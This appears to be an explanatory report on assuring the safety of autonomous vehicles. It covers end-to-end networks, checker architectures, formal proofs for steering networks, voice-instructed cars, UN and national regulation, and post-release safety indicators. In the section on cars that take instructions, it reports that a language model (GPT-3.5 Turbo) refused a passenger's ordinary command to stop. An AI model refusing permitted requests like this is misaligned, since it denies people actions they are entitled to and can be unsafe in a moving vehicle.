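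End-to-end networks also lack a single correct path to compare their output with. A pedestrian has one true position, but a careful driver might pass a parked van with a gap of 1 m or 1.5 m. A path can therefore differ greatly from the human driver's without causing harm, or differ slightly and end in a collision. Guan and colleagues conclude that scores based on this difference give limited evidence of safe driving. A better test lets the network drive, so that each action changes what the camera sees next. In simulation, this requires realistic camera images at every moment, whereas a planner that takes an object list needs only object positions and injected errors.

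Assigning requirements also becomes harder. In the BMW example, each sensor channel can have a much looser target than the whole car because the channels vote. A network that merges camera, radar and lidar data in its early layers has no separate channels to vote, so it has to meet the whole car's target alone, and demonstrating that takes millions of encounters. The probability of failure per scenario (pfs) still means the same thing, but engineers have fewer ways to estimate it.

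### Networks that still report objects

Jointly trained models can still provide some of the missing measurements. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, a research model that trains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together to improve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial system of this kind. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are sets of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements. Waymo uses these outputs to check the system while it drives. Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, makes the stronger claim that its end-to-end trained system is "fully interpretable".

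Engineers can measure errors in such an object list, but those errors need not match the errors that affect the driving. If the planner also uses embeddings, it may give too little weight to a pedestrian on the list, or brake correctly for one missing from it. A good detection score is therefore weaker evidence here than in a system whose planner sees only the list. Engineers would also have to measure how often the planned path conflicts with the listed objects, and how often the car reacts to things the list omits.

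The British company Wayve is closer to the direct design. In Sequoia Capital's undated interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive Alex Kendall accepts a description of the system, "at a very simple level", as one very large network that turns sensor data into motion. That description does not rule out intermediate outputs inside the network. A July 2026 feature by the journalist Norihiko Shirouzu describes Tesla's approach as similar.

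Wayve's system is now entering service. *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026) reported the start of service there on 3 September. Wayve, Uber and Nissan plan a pilot in Tokyo for late 2026, which will begin with a trained safety operator in each car. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz has agreed to put the system into production cars within two years. The companies describe the Mercedes version as "driving assistance", so its safety case can presumably still rely on an attentive driver.

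### Wayve's argument

*Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) explains why Wayve abandoned the conventional design. Wayve argues that a hand-designed object list can discard information that the driving decision needs. For example, a list with separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists may misrepresent a person walking beside a bicycle. The company considered perception largely mature and saw prediction and planning as the bottleneck, because engineers were writing rules for situations too varied to list.

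Hawke and colleagues argue that assurance depends on the architecture around the network as well as on the network itself. They say simpler, interpretable methods can guard against specific failures, although these methods cannot drive as flexibly. They also argue that a large, constantly changing body of empirical evidence can support the safety case, as it does in medicine. They hope such evidence will let developers revalidate an updated network quickly, but call this an open question.

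Kendall later gives more weight to architecture than to data alone. He tells Sequoia Capital that developers cannot just add data and hope that a model's false outputs disappear. He says they need a functionally safe design and a robust safety case for the car's behaviour. He is sceptical of combining a rule-based driving system with a learned one, which he thinks often adds cost and can give the worst of both. He also thinks the complaint that nobody can interpret these networks is out of date, though he considers it naive to expect to trace a complex decision to a single line of code.

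Whole-system evidence has the advantage that a road record includes every interaction between sensing, prediction and planning, so nobody has to assume that sensor failures are independent. However, developers have to build up the mileage again after each significant change. Kendall says Wayve showed journalists a Nissan driving in central Tokyo four months after first driving in the city. To complete the 3.9 million miles in RAND's injury test in those four months, 53 cars would have to drive day and night at RAND's average speed of 25 mph, with no reported injury. The fatality test would take about 3,800 cars. Evidence from other cities and vehicles could reduce these numbers, but only if developers can justify applying it to a new car with different sensors.

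Chen and colleagues, who include a Wayve employee, applied their safety-case template to Wayve's system. They accept that many of the arguments are inherently statistical and that existing standards alone cannot justify an end-to-end system. Their full template has at least 150 sub-cases. The published parts require requirement documents, a score for the dataset, audit reports and the testers' CVs, each with its own check. These items are mostly evidence about the process rather than about how often the car fails.

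### A checker that can reject the plan

The surrounding architecture could be a doer/checker arrangement. The network, or doer, proposes a path, and a simpler checker tests it against a few conditions, such as whether it crosses an occupied area or leaves too little room to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could supply some of these conditions. If the path fails, the car switches to a fallback, usually a controlled stop.

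This division lets engineers write a precise requirement for the checker's rules and test them like ordinary software. The checker also only has to determine whether the proposed way through a junction is acceptable, not find the best one. But like any monitor that guards against missed pedestrians, it must have its own perception, so the system again needs an object list as the checker's input.

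For a given scenario, the combined risk is

P(unsafe plan executed) = P(unsafe plan) × P(checker accepts it, given that it is unsafe)

Suppose the network proposes an unsafe plan in 1 of 10,000 scenarios and the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of those plans. The car then carries out an unsafe plan in 1 of 10 million scenarios. Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe plans arise because low sun hides a pedestrian from cameras that the checker also uses, and that the checker accepts all of those plans. The rate rises to about 5 in a million, roughly 50 times as high. The three-sensor vote has the same common-cause problem.

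Testing the checker separately can miss this effect. The checker may reject every one of thousands of deliberately dangerous paths on a sunny day, but those tests do not include the scenes in which the network itself failed. To show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the network's own unsafe plans, engineers would need about 3,000 such plans, and the checker would have to reject them all. If the network produces one unsafe plan per 10,000 scenarios, collecting that many would take about 30 million scenarios of ordinary driving.

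The checker can also reject good plans. If the network proposes ten paths a second and the checker wrongly rejects 1 in 100,000, with those errors spread out over time, the car would stop needlessly about once every three hours of driving. Such a stop is hazardous on a motorway. Requiring several rejections in a row before stopping would reduce needless stops but delay the response to a real danger.

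A checker with different sensors would share fewer failures with the network. The car Kendall demonstrated just before the interview used only cameras, although Wayve also works with cars that have radar and lidar. Waymo uses all three sensors and has a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its model generates. The model also produces signals for validating those paths. If the validation layer relies on these signals, or on the model's object list, a cyclist the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo does not explain how independent the layer's inputs are.

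A similar concern applies to Waymo's development tools. Its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that searches driving logs for mistakes all derive from one foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving the shared model can benefit all three. But the three could also share a blind spot. The simulator might then rarely generate a hazard that the driving software handles badly, and the Critic might not flag the resulting mistakes.

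### Proving the steering between two test conditions

Some researchers try to prove limits on what a network will do, so that engineers need not rely only on samples of its behaviour. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried this with four small steering networks in the simulator CARLA. Two networks drove on a highway loop and two on an urban arterial road. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions, while the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. Each network controlled only the steering, using one front camera, and separate software held the car at 20 mph. The car had 0.67 m (2.19 ft) of room on either side before it left its lane.

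The researchers captured a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same position, then defined every mixture of the two:

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

The strength s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog, for example). A test drive checks one value of s, but Ghalan and colleagues used bound propagation to calculate limits on the steering output for all values. This method passes a whole range of inputs through the network's layers and replaces each neuron's response with a straight line above it and another below it. The steering output cannot leave the resulting range. The calculated range is never narrower than the true one but may be wider, so the researchers divided s into 16 intervals to keep it tight.

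They then set the limit on steering error at about 0.84 degrees. By their formula, an error of that size uses up all the room in the lane if it lasts 1.85 seconds. They chose 1.85 seconds based on the failed highway laps and used the same value for the arterial road. They certified a network for a condition if its average steering deviation along the whole route stayed within this limit, even when s took a different value at each position.

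In the table, "pass" means the car stayed in its lane on the simulated laps at full strength, and "proved" means the calculated average stayed within the limit.

| Road and training | Neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | Pass, proved | Fail, not proved | Fail, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 15,456 | Pass, proved | Pass, proved | Pass, proved |
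| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | Fail, not proved | Fail, not proved | Fail, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 101,888 | Pass, not proved | Pass, not proved | Pass, proved |

All four networks also stayed in their lanes in clear conditions, where the proof is trivial because the deviation is zero by definition. The proofs agree with the drives in ten of the twelve other cases. In the two exceptions, the average exceeded the limit only if the strength changed from one position to the next, and the simulator cannot change the strength within a lap. Real fog can be patchy, so these cases may still matter on a road.

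The arterial network that had learned only from clear images would have passed a calculation made only at full strength, where its average deviation was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun. Its average deviation was worst between the tested conditions, reaching 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60. Checking only the two ends of a range can therefore miss its worst point.

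Ghalan and colleagues also use these intermediate values to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun, but this is doubtful because the laps took place at full strength, where the average deviation was within the limit. More likely, the average is a poor test of whether a car stays in its lane. On the arterial, it covers 133 positions, so a deviation of ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions would raise it by only 0.15 of the limit, although by the researchers' formula such a deviation could take the car far out of its lane. They chose the average because a test of the worst single frame rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds would be closer to their formula.

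The certificates also measure the change from the network's steering in clear conditions, not the distance from the lane's centre. The arterial network trained on all conditions already strayed up to 1.30 ft from the centre in clear weather. In low sun, it was certified even though it reached 2.19 ft, exactly its maximum allowed distance. The method proves a limit on average steering deviation, and the evidence linking that deviation to staying in the lane comes from the simulated laps.

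Other limits concern the images. The researchers rejected a mathematical fog model because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to CARLA's fog, even though the two looked fairly similar. Blended images could have the same defect, since an equal mix of a day image and a night image does not reproduce dusk. The researchers did not check this by driving at the intermediate strengths. They also left out the arterial's two intersections and rain, whose random appearance their method cannot represent. They verified small networks because larger ones require more computation.

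### What a proof leaves out of the failure rate

Even a perfect proof covers only the inputs in its set. By the bound that Kläs and colleagues used for stop signs, the overall failure probability can be as high as the share of inputs outside the set. If the set covers 99.9% of driving, the proof guarantees only that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. To guarantee at most 1 in a million, developers would have to show that no more than one input in a million falls outside the set. The proof cannot show this, because the share of inputs outside the set depends on the operational profile.

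For the steering networks, the share of inputs outside the proven set is close to 100% if one applies the definition strictly. The highway networks receive images of 84 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 numbers. At each recorded position, the proof covers only a single line through the space of possible images. A little camera noise, a new crack in the road or a car half a metre to the left would produce an image that is not on the line. A wider set would include more of these images, but the calculated limits would probably become looser. The proof is still useful for finding weaknesses, and it covers every point in a continuous range, which no test campaign could do. It reduces the need for sampling within that range but does not show how often a car on the road stays within it.

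### Cars that take instructions

Vision-language-action models combine camera images with text instructions such as "turn left here" and output driving actions, often with a written explanation. The operational profile then has to include what passengers say, how they phrase it and when they say it. Timing matters because an instruction to reverse, which may be safe in an empty car park, could kill a child who is behind the car.

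In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler system, Talk2Drive. It transcribes speech and passes the text to a general-purpose language model, which selects a driving script. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, spoke 30 commands to each of four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, refused the command "Stop here please". In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech software returned an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model selected a left lane change.

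Response times were also a problem. The fastest model averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 m. The slowest response took 105 seconds, or almost 1.5 km at that speed. Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures exist, not as an estimate of their frequency. Even if the commands were a random sample, one refusal in 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%. The researchers also mark several goals in their safety argument as incomplete, including those for evaluating the model and monitoring it in use.

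*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two templates for arguing that a model handles instructions safely. One supports the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. Yu and colleagues add "safe events" to the usual hazard analysis, so engineers also write down what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They applied the templates to SimLingo, a camera-only research model that drives in CARLA.

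The two claims have to appear together because a model that refuses every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. The templates only organise the evidence, which developers still have to produce. Yu and colleagues list nine driving situations. To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly accepts fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions in each one, testers would have to run about 300 dangerous instructions per situation, or 2,700 in all, with no wrong acceptances. The instructions would also have to resemble what passengers actually say, and 300 rewordings of one request would not count as 300 independent tests. Yu and colleagues leave to future work the handling of uncertainty, conflicts between visual and audio input, and instructions that are ambiguous or deliberately misleading.

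## What do regulators ask for, before and after release?

Outside the United States, an authority usually has to accept a developer's safety case before the car goes on sale. Authorities can set a numerical limit on risk, such as deaths per hour of driving. They can ask for a reasoned argument that the car is acceptably safe, and leave the developer to choose the measures and methods. They can also require a fixed test with a pass mark, such as stopping for a dummy pedestrian at 40 km/h.

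The UN, Britain and the United States have not set a strict numerical limit on risk for automated driving, and the EU's 2022 rules offered only an indicative one. Most of these authorities ask instead for an argument that the system is safe. A strict limit would come closest to forcing developers to build a statistical model, because nobody can drive far enough before release to demonstrate a very low risk directly.

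### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes common rules for vehicles, adopted the same requirements for ADSs under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the unanimous vote on Regulation No. 185, and 13 countries backed GTR No. 26 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, 2026). The rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

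The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles, summarises what manufacturers must provide to show that an automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. They need a safety management system, which covers the company's processes and responsibilities for controlling risk. They also need an evaluation of their test methods, a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and a way to monitor the cars after release.

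The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the World Forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley similarly writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric with a clear pass threshold.

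Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the tests are credible. For simulation, they could do this partly by comparing simulated and real failure rates, as Zhao and colleagues propose. But they could also argue from the simulator's physics and from how well it reproduces individual track tests, without estimating a failure rate.

### Who is the competent and careful driver?

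The UN rules require, "as a general concept", safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Nobody has measured this driver's crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to amend the accompanying guidance. The proposal treats the driver as a technology-neutral point of comparison and would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply it. They may compare the car with a reference driver, judge the car's behaviour, or combine approaches, and the proposal does not treat any one approach as better.

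The choice between a reference driver and a behavioural approach affects what the evidence can prove. Engineers using a reference driver might model someone who notices a cut-in after half a second and then brakes firmly, and check that the car avoids every collision this person would avoid. That gives a pass or fail for each scenario, but to estimate risk they must also include how often the scenarios occur. Engineers using a behavioural approach check whether the car does what good drivers do, such as slowing down beside parked vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a version of this for automated lane keeping, and its benchmark, according to the Department for Transport, is a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

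A driving examiner can reasonably assume that a person who notices cyclists throughout the test will notice them next week, but this inference is much weaker for a neural network. If an ADS mishandles 1 in 100,000 scenarios, a test drive with 200 scenarios has a 99.8% chance of showing nothing wrong. Passing a test is necessary, but it cannot replace an estimate of how often the system fails.

### When do the rules take effect?

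Press reports gave different dates for entry into force, partly because the two treaties work differently. UN News (2026) expected it in about a month, while All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported before the vote that the global regulation would take effect immediately.

Under a formal notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), Regulation No. 185 will be considered adopted and enter into force about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound on that date.

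The vote on 24 June established GTR No. 26, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and must notify the World Forum if it decides it cannot. China has announced a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

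### The EU, Britain and the United States

The EU has come closest to requiring a numerical risk limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022; current consolidated version 24 March 2026), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a numerical risk criterion, but only an indicative one. Showing with 95% confidence, by driving alone, that the death rate is below, say, 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years. A manufacturer that adopts such a strict limit therefore needs some kind of model to show before release that its vehicles meet it.

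Britain has chosen to base the argument for a car's safety on its behaviour. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed ten principles, such as responding to hazards proactively and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver, so a better-than-average crash record, such as Waymo's, does not by itself show that a car meets it. Any comparison with human drivers should also use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, in comparable places. The government must report every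 year on whether both aims are being met, so it will have to measure safety after release, even though it sets no numerical target before release.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley found no federal regulation specific to ADSs as of March 2026. American officials voted for GTR No. 26, and that vote commits them to consider the rules but not to adopt them. NHTSA asked the public whether the draft would conflict with existing vehicle standards or slow innovation. For now, it relies mainly on the reports companies must file about certain incidents after release. NHTSA has asked for permission to continue this reporting for three more years, with simpler requirements focused on safety-critical information. The simpler requirements would reduce the burden on companies but could leave less material for independent studies like that of Teoh and colleagues.

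### Would a numerical target help?

Stating a safety claim as a number lets outsiders show when it is wrong. Two companies can both argue that their cars drive carefully, and a regulator may have no agreed way to judge which argument is better. If both must stay below the same injury rate, the regulator can compare their records with that limit.

*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes replacing the competent and careful driver benchmark with a two-part target. "Gain" requires a tenfold improvement on human driving overall. "Guard" forbids performance worse than human driving in any single ODD, so that a company cannot hide dangerous driving in one place behind a good average. The article's case against the present benchmark starts from the more than 40,000 people who died on American roads in 2023, but this argument is weakened because the toll includes crashes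 by drivers who were neither competent nor careful.

Whether Waymo's cars would meet a tenfold safety target depends on the outcome measured. Human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so the fleet would fail on that measure. For serious injuries the ratio is about 19, so the fleet would appear to pass, but the 95% interval extends down to about 7. To make such a target meaningful, a regulator would have to specify the outcome, the benchmark and the required confidence.

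The Guard part needs even more data, because each ODD has to be judged separately. Running many tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 20 ODDs, and the regulator tests each one separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one ODD wrongly appears worse is then 64%. A stricter test would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems.

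The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target mainly for practical reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' records have been unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a new car. These are good reasons not to require proof from driving records alone, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to require developers to estimate the risk, state a range and explain their assumptions. A lack of data also makes it harder to show that a car matches careful and competent drivers, even if the standard contains no number.

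Koopman and Widen, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, object to judging safety mainly by a single figure for net risk. They want an acceptably safe car to meet several criteria, including a positive risk balance under comparable conditions, no transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, no negligent driving and conformity with industry safety standards. Developers can measure several of these, so quantitative evidence still has a role.

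A numerical limit also risks false precision. In the three-sensor vote, the estimated failure probability nearly tripled once the sensors shared 1% of their failures. If a rule set the limit between the two estimates, the design would pass or fail depending on an assumption that is very hard to test before release. Developers would have an incentive to assume that the sensors fail independently. A numerical limit seems useful only if the regulator also examines the assumptions behind the estimate and somebody keeps checking them once the cars are on the road.

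### Indicators tied to assumptions

Engineers can do that checking with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if no one has been hurt. The examples below are invented, though two of the claims come from the day and night example.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold for a review |
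|---|---|---|
| Night driving makes up at most 15% of scenarios | Share of scenarios at night, each week | 13% |
| Camera and radar rarely miss the same object | Objects that only the lidar tracked, per 1,000 hours | Twice the rate in tests before release |
| Situations outside the model are rarer than 1 in 870,000 | Logged scenarios that fit no class | 1 in a million |

The first threshold is below the assumed maximum so that developers have time to act. Crash counts are "lagging" measures because they change only after harm has occurred. Night driving is a "leading" measure because it can reveal a higher risk before any crash. Proposed additions to the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, refer manufacturers to existing industry documents on such measures, including best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

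The UN rules combine monitoring with formal reports. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January 2026 draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, and cars to store safety-relevant data. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences but creates no new obligations.

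### A cut-in rate that turns out too low

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an indicator can change a risk estimate. A developer releases a motorway system with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from cut-ins. The safety case assumes one cut-in per hour, of which 2% are tight. The car collides in 5 of every million tight cut-ins and in 2 of every 100 million ordinary ones, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. The risk is therefore

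(0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.98 × 2 × 10⁻⁸) × 0.1 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

In its first month the fleet drives 10,000 hours and records 15,000 cut-ins, of which 600 are tight.

| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All cut-ins per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Tight cut-ins per hour | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Risk from tight cut-ins, per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Risk from ordinary cut-ins, per hour | 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
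| Total | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The new estimate is well above the limit. An indicator that counted only the total number of cut-ins would have missed this. It would have shown a rise of 50%, and multiplying the original risk by 1.5 gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is still acceptable.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the 200 tight cut-ins the developer expected. Tight cut-ins tend to cluster because congestion produces many at once. But even if clustering made the variance of the count ten times as large as for independent events, the 95% interval would run from about 450 to 750. At the lower end, the risk is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

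Measurement error is a more serious possibility. The car's own perception system measures the gaps, and it may record some ordinary cut-ins as tight. If it did so for 2% of ordinary cut-ins, only about 306 of the 600 recorded as tight would really be tight, and the risk would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, just within the limit. Engineers should therefore check a sample of the recordings before settling on a new estimate, and could restrict the system in the meantime.

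They also need to find out why the rate is higher. If other drivers have learned that the automated car always leaves a long gap, they may cut in more closely than anyone did in the tests. The collision probability for tight cut-ins would then be out of date too. If it doubled, the total risk would reach 6.3 × 10⁻⁸, more than three times the limit.

Suppose the recordings confirm the count and the collision probability has not changed. Suppose also that 70% of the tight cut-ins occurred near busy junctions, which account for 15% of the driving hours. If the developer switches the system off there, 180 tight cut-ins remain in 8,500 hours. If ordinary cut-ins occur at the same hourly rate as before, the risk falls to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The traffic monitor that exida proposed would apply a similar restriction while the car is driving.

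All this can happen before the first crash. At the higher risk, the fleet would have one cut-in collision in about 3 million hours of driving, or 25 years at 10,000 hours a month, so incident reports alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Events that nobody put in the model

Cut-in rates are easy to monitor because the safety case already contains them. Unforeseen events have no indicator of their own, but developers can estimate how many kinds they have yet to see. The Good–Turing method, from statistics, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

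chance that the next scenario is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total scenarios

Suppose a fleet has logged 2 million scenarios, and reviewers have found 40 unusual kinds of scenario that each occurred once. The chance that the next scenario is of a new kind is then about 1 in 50,000. That is far above the 1 in 870,000 allowed in the day and night example, so the developer would have to show that the car copes with most new kinds of scenario.

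The method relies on future driving resembling past driving and on somebody recognising a new kind of event when it occurs. A perception system may record an unfamiliar vehicle as an ordinary car, and the log will contain nothing unusual. Reports from police, firefighters, passengers and other drivers can reveal events that the system misclassified. These reports can't reliably give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, but a single report can prove that the model is incomplete.

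### Software that changes after approval

Regulators are still working out how approval should apply to a model that changes. After the April 2026 session of the UN drafting group, GlobalAutoRegs listed system updates, their thresholds and the practical side of in-service monitoring among the topics for further work. The group has since asked for authority to draft amendments to both new instruments. A Dutch paper for an October 2026 meeting on AI in vehicles describes an approach that covers a system's whole life cycle and avoids re-approving each model update.

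Avoiding re-approval would let developers correct dangerous faults sooner. It would also mean relying more on the manufacturer's own processes and on monitoring, because a good record for one version of a network is only limited evidence about the next. The indicators help because a new version does not necessarily change how often other drivers cut in, so developers can keep that part of the model.

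A model that continued to learn inside each car would be much harder to assess. An ordinary update gives engineers one new version to test before they send it to the fleet. If 1,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, there would soon be 1,000 different networks. If the fleet drove 10,000 hours a month, each network would have only about ten hours of evidence after a month. The fleet's average failure rate could look acceptable even if a few cars had become dangerous. To rely on that average, the developer would have to prove a limit on how far learning could change any one car's driving, or test each changed network before it took control.
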